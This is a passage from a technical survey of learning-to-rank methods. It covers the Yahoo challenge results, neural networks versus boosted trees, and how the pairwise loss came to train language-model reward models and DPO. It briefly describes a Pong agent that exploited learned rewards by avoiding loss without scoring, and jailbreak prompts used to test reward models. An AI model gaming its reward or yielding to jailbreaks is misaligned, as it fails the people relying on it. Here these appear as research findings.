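| Gottschalk and Vogel | Random forests and boosted trees | 0.46786 |
| Parakhin, Microsoft | (declined the prize) | 0.46695 |
| Pavlov and Brunk, Yandex | Regression trees with bagging and boosting | 0.46678 |
| Sorokina, Yandex | Trees with bagging and boosting | 0.46616 |
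| Baseline: boosted regression trees | Squared error on single pages | 0.46201 |
| Baseline: Ranking SVM | Linear function trained on pairs | 0.43680 |
| Baseline: one text-match feature | No training | 0.42853 |

All the winning systems in the challenge combined many decision trees, but of those that the overview describes, only the first-place system used LambdaMART. Burges, Svore and colleagues built it and described it in *Learning to Rank using an Ensemble of Lambda-Gradient Models*. It combined eight LambdaMART models, two LambdaRank networks and two logistic regressions. The team trained half of the LambdaMART models to optimize ERR and half to optimize NDCG. They tried several ways of weighting the 12 models, but simply adding the normalized scores worked as well as any.

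The winner's lead over second place was not statistically significant (p = 0.26), but its lead over third place was. Chapelle and Chang also calculated that choosing the best of the top ten systems' rankings for each query would give an ERR of 0.4972, and concluded that there was still room for improvement. This figure is too optimistic as a target because it uses the test grades to choose the rankings, and the best of ten would score higher than any single system even if the systems differed only by chance.

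In track 2, the top four scores ranged from 0.46348 to 0.46169. The fourth-place system, by Geurts and Louppe, used none of the American data, so no team clearly beat training on local data alone.

### What the contest shows about training on pairs

The winner was only 1.4% better than the plain regression trees of Chapelle and Chang, who had believed that advanced ranking methods could greatly improve relevance. These trees predict a number for each page separately. Chapelle and Chang offer two explanations for the larger gains in published papers. Some of those gains may have been luck on small datasets. Most of the papers also used linear functions, which can't fit all the grades, so the choice of loss determines which mistakes they make. A large set of trees is flexible enough for that choice to matter less.

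The regression baseline also benefited from its target, R(y), which is the DCG gain divided by 16. With enough data, a flexible function trained by squared error predicts the average target for pages with the same features, and sorting by that average gives the highest expected DCG. Squared error can favor the worse of two rankings, but this matters less as the fit improves.

These results don't show that training on pairs is useless. The Ranking SVM scored far below the regression trees, but it used a linear function, so its loss may have contributed little to the gap. The winner's small lead can't be credited to its loss either, because the winner averaged 12 models, which usually helps by itself. Track 2 offers a closer comparison. Kuralenok's YetiRank, a pairwise method for boosted trees that allows for uncertainty in the editors' grades, came first. Li's system, which treated the grades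 as four yes-or-no classification problems, came second. Their scores differed by only 0.0003 (p = 0.71).

The contest also suited pointwise methods because professional editors had graded every page on one scale, which clicks and purchases don't provide.

Qin and colleagues compared losses more cleanly by training the same kind of neural network with each one. The table gives NDCG over the top ten results, multiplied by 100.

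| Loss | Family | Web30K | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss on single documents | Pointwise | 48.47 | 69.51 |
| RankNet | Pairwise | 48.98 | 71.81 |
| LambdaRank | Pairwise, weighted by NDCG | 48.85 | 70.88 |
| Softmax | Listwise | 50.35 | 72.49 |

RankNet beat the pointwise loss on both datasets, but its lead on Web30K was small, and it fell behind when only the first result counted (46.05 against 47.65). The softmax loss did best. With boosted trees, however, Bruch and colleagues had found that LambdaMART beat the softmax loss, so the best loss seems to depend on the kind of model.

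### Neural networks against boosted trees

By 2020, many papers claimed that neural networks ranked better than LambdaMART. Qin and colleagues found that these claims often relied on comparisons with a weak implementation. LambdaMART has two popular public implementations, one in the RankLib library and a much better one in Microsoft's LightGBM. The neural methods that Qin and colleagues examined sometimes beat RankLib's version but always lost to LightGBM's.

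They then built a stronger network that takes the logarithm of each feature, adds random noise to the training data, and lets each document's score depend on the other documents in the list. On Istella, the logarithm alone raised NDCG over the top five from 64.72 to 67.09.

The table gives NDCG over the top ten results, multiplied by 100. The last row is a 2026 method.

| Method | Web30K | Yahoo, track 1 | Istella |
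|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking SVM, linear | 36.50 | 72.60 | 55.29 |
| LambdaMART, RankLib | 46.46 | 74.58 | 65.91 |
| LambdaMART, LightGBM | 51.48 | 78.02 | 76.07 |
| Qin and colleagues' network | 52.88 | 77.66 | 75.30 |
| Average of 3 to 5 such networks | 53.73 | 77.97 | 76.44 |
| DenoiseRank | 54.60 | 78.42 | 75.82 |

The averaged networks beat LightGBM's LambdaMART on Web30K and Istella and tied with it on Yahoo. Qin and colleagues considered this a fair comparison because LambdaMART also combines many models, adding up hundreds of trees.

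*DenoiseRank* (Wang, Nakov and Liang, 2026) trains a network to recover relevance grades after random noise has been added to them. To rank new documents, the network starts from random grades and removes the noise step by step. DenoiseRank has the highest score on Web30K. On Yahoo it scores higher than LambdaMART on the top ten results but slightly lower on the top five. On Istella it scores lower than LambdaMART, with 70.00 against 74.95 when only the first result counts. Wang and colleagues suggest that their method suits Web30K's fairly long lists, but Istella's lists are even longer. *From Noise to Order* (Ebrahimi, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to the pointwise and RankNet losses. It reports gains over the ordinary versions but leaves trying for the best overall scores to later work.

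After more than a decade, no neural method has beaten boosted trees by a clear margin on every one of these datasets. Networks have an advantage when grades are scarce because they can first learn from ungraded data, as *Pretrained Deep Models Outperform GBDTs in Learning-to-Rank Under Label Scarcity* argues.

Scores can differ more between implementations of one method than between methods. Gomez, Wang and Fu tested a new listwise loss for boosted trees on WEB10K in *Metric-agnostic Learning-to-Rank via Boosting and Rank Approximation* (2026, first published in 2023). It reached an NDCG of 0.500 over the top ten, against 0.490 for LambdaMART in LightGBM. LambdaMART scored 0.480 in XGBoost and 0.449 in RankLib, so its scores across the three programs varied by about four times the new loss's gain over LightGBM.

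Scores from different papers may not be comparable even on the same test pages. The 2010 regression baseline had an NDCG of 0.790 on Yahoo's track 1 data, higher than any method in the table above. Even the single text-match feature scored 0.732, slightly more than Qin and colleagues' Ranking SVM. One possible reason is that evaluation programs give different scores to a query with no relevant pages.

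### What these datasets leave out

The Yahoo, Microsoft and Istella sets in the table contain numeric features instead of text, so nobody can use them to test a language model that reads the query and the page. Collections with text, such as MS MARCO, usually lack the features that boosted trees need. A 2022 collection from Istella's search engine has both, but it has only 2,198 test queries.

The grades also come from assessors rather than people doing their own searches, so researchers who study learning from clicks on these datasets have to simulate the clicks. In *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026), simulated users read from the top and click with a probability that depends on the document's grade. One type clicks on every relevant document, another looks for a single result, and a third clicks on almost anything. Real users may behave differently,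 and the failure of click corrections on Baidu's logs shows how much that can matter.

Each dataset also fixes the candidate documents in advance. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026), which still uses Web30K and a smaller Istella set, describes the documents as preselected. A new method can only reorder what earlier systems found, so the datasets can't measure whether it would find pages those systems missed. They also contain few of the bad pages that a live engine must keep out. In Yahoo's American data, 78% of the pages were graded Fair or better, so a function that orders them well might still do badly on the whole web.

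## How the pairwise loss came to train reward models, 2000 to the present

A program that produces language can use the ranking methods of search engines to order its own drafts and keep the best one. Pairwise ranking entered language processing this way in 2000, through RankBoost, and by 2011 developers were using it to tune translation systems. Reward models for language came later. They use the same loss as RankNet, but the researchers whose work they built on credited a different source for it.

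### Choosing among parses and sentences

A parser takes a sentence and returns a tree showing its grammatical structure, meaning how the words group into phrases. In 2000, Michael Collins trained a second model, a reranker, to reorder the candidate trees that an existing parser proposed for each sentence. Collins and Koo (2005) describe the method in full in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*. The reranker scores a tree by multiplying the logarithm of the parser's probability by a weight, then adding a weight for each property the tree has, from a set of about 500,000. One such property is that the tree contains a sentence made up of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The reranker can use any property of the finished tree, whereas adding a property to a parser that builds trees step by step may mean redesigning the steps.

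The training sentences, from the Wall Street Journal, came with correct trees, so a program could score each candidate tree against the right answer and nobody had to compare trees by hand. The score was the F-measure, which is 100% for a perfect match. A boosting method related to RankBoost then fitted the reranker's weights to rank the best candidate for each sentence above the others. The reranker raised the F-measure from 88.2% to 89.75%, which reduced the error by 13%.

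In some experiments, Collins and Koo multiplied each pair's exponential loss by the difference in F-measure between its two parse trees. If the best tree scores 92% and two others score 91% and 60%, the pair with the 60% tree counts 32 times as much as the pair with the 91% tree. This improved results on their development data. LambdaRank, which weights pairs by their effect on NDCG, later applied a similar idea to search.

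They also described a logarithmic loss. If M_j is the best tree's score minus the score of candidate j, the loss for one sentence is

log(1 + Σ_j e^(−M_j)).

This is the logistic pairwise loss when there is one competitor, and the softmax loss with a target of 1 for the best candidate when there are several. Collins and Koo took this loss from log-linear models, which language researchers had used since the 1990s, but they chose boosting for its speed and its good record on other tasks.

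Walker, Rambow and Rogati (2001), in *SPoT*, got their preferences from people rather than from an answer key, as Collins had. Their program phrased the replies of a telephone travel system, which might need to confirm a trip from Newark to Dallas on September 1 and ask for a departure time in the same turn. A generator combined these pieces at random into as many as 20 versions per turn. Two expert judges rated 1,868 versions, covering 100 turns, on a scale from 1 to 5. RankBoost then trained on pairs of versions for the same turn whose average ratings differed, so a turn with 20 versions supplied at most 190 pairs.

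The learned rules were easy to read. Starting with a confirmation added 0.94 to a version's score, while using two or more pronouns subtracted 0.85. On turns held out from training, the ranker's choices had a mean rating of 4.56, compared with 4.82 for the best available version and 2.76 for a random one. The ranker therefore achieved 87% of the possible improvement over random choice.

The same two judges supplied the training data and the test ratings, so these figures might reflect only their taste. A separate test with 60 people somewhat eases this concern, as it found no statistically significant difference between the ranker's choices and either the judges' favorites or the output of a hand-written system that engineers had refined over a long period. The judges' ratings took about three person-days.

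### Tuning translation systems

A statistical translation system of the 2000s produced many candidate translations of a sentence and chose the one with the highest score, a weighted sum of its features. The standard tuning method, MERT, searched for the weights that made the chosen translations do best on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with human translations. MERT worked for a couple of dozen features but not for thousands.

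Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, replaced this search with a classifier trained on the differences between candidates' feature vectors, the method that Herbrich and colleagues had used for ordinal regression. In one example, the candidate translations of the French sentence "il ne va pas" are "he goes not", with features (2, 4), and "she not go", with features (6, 1). The first is closer to the reference translations, so the difference vector (−4, 3) becomes a positive training example and (4, −3) a negative one. When the classifier is logistic regression, the loss is the same as RankNet's with a linear scoring function.

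Using all the pairs would have produced billions of training examples. Hopkins and May drew 5,000 random pairs for each source sentence, discarded those whose BLEU-style scores differed by less than 0.05, and kept the 50 with the largest differences. They wanted the system to separate good translations from bad ones rather than rank translations of similar quality.

They tested the method on Urdu, Arabic and Chinese, with two kinds of translation system for each. With the usual 15 to 19 features, it beat MERT in four of the six tests, tied in one and lost one, and their BLEU scores never differed by more than 0.8 points. With several hundred to several thousand features, MERT failed completely, while the pairwise method matched or slightly beat MIRA, a more complicated alternative, in all six tests. The extra features raised the pairwise method's BLEU score by up to 1.3 points, but lowered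 it slightly in one test. The gain in quality was small, and the main advantage was that a developer could add the method to an existing system in a few hours.

### Rewards for robots and games

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. The reward is hard to define for a task such as cleaning a table. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a neural network to supply the reward. People watched two clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The network learned to predict their choices, the agent learned to collect the predicted reward, and people then compared new clips of the agent.

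The network gives a reward r to each moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of these rewards. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P = e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)), where s₁ and s₂ are the two sums.

If the moments of one clip have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and those of the other have 0.4, −0.1 and 0.1, the sums are 1.0 and 0.4 and P is about 0.65. The person never indicates which moment made a clip better, so the network has to learn this from many comparisons.

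On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned a good deal on most of the seven games but failed to get past the first level of Qbert. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

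Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people can answer carelessly even when the comparison is obvious. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05 and greatly reduces the harm from wrong labels. The table shows how strongly one wrong label pulls two scores in the wrong direction.

| Lead of the truly better item | Logistic loss | With 10% random answers |
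|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The adjusted loss can't exceed 3.0 for any pair, so it is no longer convex in the score difference, a drawback it shares with the bounded fidelity loss once proposed for search.

Christiano and colleagues also compared pairs with ratings, as search researchers had done. One version of the network learned from comparisons, and another learned by squared error from the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely there. On Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to its sign, neither version was consistently better. They had chosen comparisons mainly because people find it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. The experiment did not test that advantage, because the second version learned from exact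 rewards instead of human scores.

### From clips to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labelers read a prompt and chose the best of four responses, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over several options. The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. Its loss was the negative logarithm of

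e^(r(x, y_b))/Σ_i e^(r(x, y_i)),

where y_b is the chosen response and the sum runs over all four. This is the Plackett–Luce probability that y_b comes first, and the loss has the same form as Collins and Koo's logarithmic loss for parse trees.

In two of the tasks, the model continued a story, either in a cheerful style or with vivid physical description. After training on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. A model trained on 20,000 comparisons did hardly any better.

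Summarization was harder. Models trained on 60,000 comparisons learned to copy whole sentences from the article and skip unimportant opening ones. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers mainly checked for copying because it is a quick way to check accuracy.

Their training data consisted largely of pairs similar in quality, the kind that Hopkins and May had thrown away, because all four responses usually came from the same model. The researchers agreed with each other on the best of four about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers on only 38% of the cheerfulness comparisons and 46% of the comparisons of Reddit summaries.

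*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon and colleagues, returned to pairwise comparisons. Labelers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and the reward model learned to predict the log odds that a summary was the better one. The language model then trained with this prediction as its reward. Stiennon and colleagues collected the labels in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended, because continuous collection had made it hard to catch poor labelers in time. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), people preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time.

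### The two losses side by side

For a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and another response y_l, the usual reward-model loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function.

RankNet's loss for two pages with scores s_i and s_j and a target probability P̄ is

−P̄ log σ(s_i − s_j) − (1 − P̄) log σ(s_j − s_i).

When P̄ is 1, the second term disappears and the two losses are identical, with the prompt in place of the query and the response in place of the page. Christiano and colleagues' loss matches RankNet's for other values of P̄ too. They recorded each judgment as a pair of shares, such as 1 and 0 for a clear choice or 0.5 and 0.5 for a tie, and these shares are RankNet's P̄ and 1 − P̄. They discarded only the pairs that a person couldn't compare.

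Reward models for language compare only responses to the same prompt, but Christiano and colleagues often compared clips that began in different situations, because they didn't assume they could reset the agent to a chosen starting point. They acknowledged that this makes a person's choice harder to interpret, since one clip may look better only because it had a better start.

### Several responses to one prompt

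If a labeler ranks K responses instead of choosing between two, each prompt supplies K(K − 1)/2 pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides the reward-model loss by this number. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses would contribute 36 pairs and dominate the total, just as queries with long result lists do in search.

Training on whole rankings also takes much less compute than training on separate pairs. Nine responses form 36 pairs, which take 72 passes through the network when handled one at a time, but scoring each response once takes only nine. RankNet's faster version reduced the number of passes in the same way, by summing the gradients for each page. The reduction matters more for reward models because each pass takes far more compute. The reward model in the 2023 study had 13 billion parameters, while RankNet's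 largest network for search had two layers.

Summing may also reduce overfitting. Ziegler and colleagues trained on each comparison only once to keep the model from memorizing their small dataset. But even in a single pass, each response in a ranking of nine would affect eight different updates if the pairs were handled separately, compared with one if the pushes are summed.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain less information than 36 separate judgments. A person can sort nine responses with about 20 comparisons, and one careless placement can reverse several pairs. The loss nevertheless treats the pairs as independent. Bayesian personalized ranking does the same with the thousands of preferences it derives from one purchase.

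### Did the loss come from search?

RankNet used this loss on neural networks 12 years before Christiano and colleagues did, but reward models did not necessarily inherit it from web search. The table lists the earlier methods each group credited for its way of learning from rankings or preferences.

| Work | Task | Credited methods |
|---|---|---|
| Collins and Koo | Parsing | RankBoost, log-linear models |
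| Walker and colleagues | Phrasing of spoken replies | RankBoost, Collins's reranker |
| Hopkins and May | Translation | Herbrich and colleagues, RankBoost, RankNet, ListNet |
| Christiano and colleagues | Robots and games | Bradley–Terry model, Luce and Shepard's choice rule, Elo ratings, Akrour and colleagues |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Continuing and summarizing text | Christiano and colleagues |

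The first three rows show a clear line from ranking research to language processing, but it doesn't continue into the last two. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their loss follows the Bradley–Terry model, citing the 1952 paper. They also described it as a special case of a rule for human choice from the psychologists Luce and Shepard, and compared it to the Elo system for rating chess players. They didn't cite RankNet, RankBoost or the Ranking SVM. Ziegler and colleagues, who took the approach from them, cited neither those ranking methods nor any of the older statistical work.

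Work on reward models may still have drawn on learning to rank. A reference list includes only the influences that people acknowledge, and by 2017 the pairwise loss had been in wide use for a decade, so some of the researchers may well have met it in work on search or recommendation. The basic plan of learning a reward from preferences and then optimizing it came from Akrour and colleagues, whose 2012 and 2014 papers could also have passed on ideas from ranking.

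But this loss can be derived without RankNet. If a score difference represents the log odds of a preference, fitting the scores by maximum likelihood gives the logistic loss directly. RankNet's developers didn't build on the Bradley–Terry model, which they cited only to call it too restrictive. They credited a 1988 paper by Baum and Wilczek for the logistic function. The evidence therefore suggests that reward models got the loss separately from RankNet, through the 1952 Bradley–Terry model, which their papers acknowledge as the source. Work on search first showed at large scale that the loss could train neural networks, but there is no sign in the papers that reward models depended on that work.

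Reward models are also more like chess ratings than search scores, because training a language model uses the size of the score differences and not just their order. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a reward difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 points. Doubling all of a search engine's scores leaves its rankings unchanged, but doubling a reward model's scores changes the language model trained on it.

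The reason lies in a penalty that Ziegler and colleagues subtracted from the reward. If ρ is the original language model and π is the one in training, the quantity to maximize is the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)).

The penalty grows as the new model gives its responses more probability than the original did. It keeps the text coherent and the responses similar to those in the reward model's training comparisons. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty, and the optimal π is proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

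Suppose two responses were equally probable under the original model, their rewards differ by 2, and β is 1. In the ideal trained model, the better response is e², or 7.4, times as probable as the other. Doubling the rewards makes it 55 times as probable. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ratio, as in search. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled each reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that β kept the same meaning across training runs.

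### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the ideal model also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) depends on the prompt but not on the response. In a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, c(x) cancels, like any constant added to both scores. The reward difference is then β times the difference between two log-probability ratios, and a language model can compute both ratios by itself.

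*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses these ratios as the scores in the pairwise loss:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/ρ(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/ρ(y_l|x))).

The language model itself is the scoring function, and minimizing the logistic loss directly raises the probability of preferred responses relative to the others. Training therefore needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

For example, suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. The log ratios are 0.69 and −0.69. With β = 1, the model predicts the preference with probability 0.80. With β = 0.1, the same change gives only 0.53. To reach 0.80, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities would have to change by a factor of about a million. If the preferred response has 100 words and the other response's probability stays the same, each word needs to become only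 about 15% more probable for this to happen.

The pairs in the loss usually come from a fixed collection, which may be a weakness. Ziegler and colleagues tested something similar with reinforcement learning. They trained one summarizer only on comparisons of the original model's output, and another on comparisons that they kept collecting as the model changed. For the Reddit posts, labelers preferred the second summarizer's output 71% of the time. For the two style tasks, continuing to collect comparisons made no difference. Christiano and colleagues had seen a worse result in the Atari game Pong, where an agent trained only on early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score. One remedy would be to collect new comparisons from the updated model and train again, though this would require more labeling.

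The experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization* used a language model, GPT-4, to compare pairs of summaries or dialogue responses. Each pair was presented in random order, so a preference for the first position would not favor either method on average. For summaries, the researchers wrote two versions of the instructions. One version defined the better summary as the one that better covered the most important points, and the other added that a good summary is concise and leaves out irrelevant details. A longer summary can more easily cover every important point, so a judge with only the first instruction might favor length. The instructions therefore determine which response counts as better, as the wording of a grading scale does for assessors of search results.

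## Assumptions that reward models share with web-search ranking

Training a language model uses the size of the reward model's scores as well as their order, and the training changes which responses the language model writes. Assumptions that do little harm in a search engine, which only sorts pages, can therefore do more harm in a reward model.

Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one or call a tie. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site ranks models by Bradley–Terry scores, which assume that preferences are transitive and that comparisons are sampled without bias. Arena scores a whole model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one response to one prompt, so a fault in Arena's scores may not appear in a reward model.

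### One score per item

Herbrich and colleagues remarked that the best classifier of pairs can be intransitive, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. A search engine cannot use such cycles because it must show results in a list. Standard reinforcement learning also rules them out because it needs a reward model to give each response a single number.

The Bradley–Terry model also requires the log odds of preferring A to C to equal the sum of the log odds for A over B and B over C. If people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 60% of the time, their preferences are transitive but don't fit the model. With the same number of votes on each pair, the part that no set of scores can fit makes up one ninth of the total squared log odds.

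Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found that this share was 4.2% in 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models, excluding ties. In simulated votes that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, chance alone produced an average share of 2.5% and rarely one as high as 4.2% (p = 0.008). No single set of scores therefore fits the votes exactly, but the misfit is small. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, compared with the 1 bit in a fair coin flip, and part of that loss is noise. No individual cycle stood out. The evidence weakened when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides (p = 0.06).

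A larger study, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. It found that some of the misfit lies in votes between related models, which are more one-sided than the models' scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against the same opponents imply only 60.3%. The table shows how many times larger the log odds are than the scores predict, relative to pairs of unrelated models.

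| Relation between the two models | Votes from 2023–2024 | Votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Different sizes, same generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Same company, different generation | 1.12 | 1.17 |

Multiplying the odds by 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. The 2025 dataset is much smaller and its individual figures are uncertain, but together they differ from the Bradley–Terry prediction (p = 0.004).

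The economist Gérard Debreu described the likely reason in 1960 with the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. Choosing between either recording and something quite different is a matter of taste, but choosing between the two recordings depends on the few details in which they differ. Most listeners may agree on those details, and a single score per item can't represent this pattern.

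Correcting for relationships between models barely changes the ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues did so, no model moved by more than 8 Elo points on the main dataset, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one, since the predicted odds between related models are about 9% too close to even. Asking people to compare the two versions directly avoids this bias. In simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while estimates from votes against other opponents were still off by 2.5 points however many votes there were.

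Reward models often train on two responses from the same language model, which are near-copies in this sense. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of summaries. They found a factor of 1.17 for pairs from the same model, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone, so they treat the question as open.

When labelers choose the best of several responses, as they did for Ziegler and colleagues, the softmax loss makes a related assumption, that the odds between two responses don't depend on the other options. Two near-copies may instead split their supporters and leave a third option ahead. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four language models as judges choosing among answers to 200 prompts. Replacing an unrelated answer with a near-copy of answer A raised the odds of the judges choosing answer B over A by about 10%. Within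 single prompts the estimate was only 3%, with a margin of error that included zero. The within-prompt estimate is the relevant one for a reward model, which always compares responses to the same prompt.

Language models used as judges are sometimes intransitive, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models compare three language models' answers to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo gave intransitive judgments on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from three coin flips. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the instructions, however, no cycles remained among the models. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to a tournament among 20 models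 also gave a ranking closer to Arena's than comparing each model with one fixed opponent did (Kendall's tau of 0.86 against 0.82).

### Models that allow cycles

The theoretical case against a single score is much stronger than the empirical one. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can reproduce the majority's choice on every pair only if the majority's choices contain no cycle. They also proved that if there are at least three labelers, and each draws a ranking at random from a distribution that gives every order some chance, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

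If three labelers each rank three responses completely at random, their majority choices form a cycle with probability 1/18. A hundred responses contain 161,700 sets of three, so the expected number of cycles is about 9,000. Requiring no cycles is a very strict test, however, because a single cycle counts as failure, even if all three responses in it are bad and the language model would never write them. Real labelers also agree more than random ones do.

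Several methods drop the single score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced the general preference model, which gives each response a vector instead of a number. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the log odds that one is preferred to another are proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all with the same odds.

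Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that such a model has trouble with a response that beats every member of a cycle. They therefore added an ordinary score difference to the cyclic term. The table shows the accuracy of each kind of model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where most tasks require picking the best of four responses. For the two methods with vectors, it shows the accuracy for the better of two vector sizes.

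| Language model underneath | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Score plus cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The general preference model did no better than a single score on the larger language model, and the combined model gained less than a point. Small design choices had effects of a similar size. For instance, removing one of the combined model's constraints raised its score with the larger vectors from 70.67 to 71.25. A benchmark based on choosing the best answer is also close to transitive by design, so a cyclic term can improve results only slightly.

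Arena votes provide similar evidence. Bakshi and colleagues found that flexible models with hundreds of parameters improved the prediction of new votes by at most 0.02%, and did worse on pairs of language models absent from the training data. A correction with four to six parameters, based on how the language models are related or how similar their answers look, did better than all of them, mostly by predicting ties.

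Another approach is to keep the single score and clean the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for clusters of conflicting labels, including cycles and near ties, before they can dominate the training. In the paper's own check, labels that people and language models produced together reached 93% agreement on objective comparisons and 84% on subjective ones, against 81% and 76% for labels from people alone. The same cleaned data could also be used to train a model that allows cycles.

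### One rater for everyone

A search engine pools the clicks of people who want different things, so Joachims suggested fitting separate ranking functions to small groups of users. A results page reduces this problem because it has room for several kinds of result. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so everyone gets the kind of answer that the pooled preference favors.

Suppose 60% of raters value response A over response B by 3 units, and the other 40% value B over A by 6. The average is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6, so B is better on average. Now let each rater choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Raters in the larger group choose A with probability 0.953 and those in the smaller group with probability 0.002, so A wins

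0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 57%

of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these choices scores A higher than B by 0.29.

If the smaller group preferred B by 4 units instead of 6, A would be better by 0.2 units on average, but its share of the choices would rise only from 57% to 58%. The share changes little because a person with a strong preference and a person with a moderate one choose the same response. Search engines that learn from preferences have the same limitation, although a graded relevance label can at least record that a page is perfect and not merely better than another.

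Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, if the data omit something that affects raters' choices. They call the missing information, such as a rater's identity, hidden context. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admission. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms the few who need it.

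They also showed what the Bradley–Terry fit does recover. If the comparisons cover all pairs equally often and the scoring function can take any form, the fitted scores put the responses in the order of their Borda counts. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another response. (The name comes from a voting rule.) Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

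| Response | Share preferring it to the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.60 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.70 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.20 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score. This isn't necessarily bad, since nobody ranks B last and 40% rank A last. However, A would score higher than B if C weren't in the data, so a developer who adds a weak response to the comparisons can change which of two good ones the reward model puts first. The Borda result also depends on even sampling. Duchi and colleagues' example against the logistic loss had far more judgments for some pairs than for others. The fitted order there followed neither the majority nor the total judgments for and against each item.

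Pooling does no harm in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the fitted scores order the responses by average value. Problems arise when some responses divide people much more than others do. They caution that the average isn't always a better target than Borda count, because it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences. Borda count has a known weakness too, since raters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

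They tested the idea on a public dataset of comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The hidden context was which of these goals the rater had followed. They then gave each reward model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher.

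| Training data and method | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

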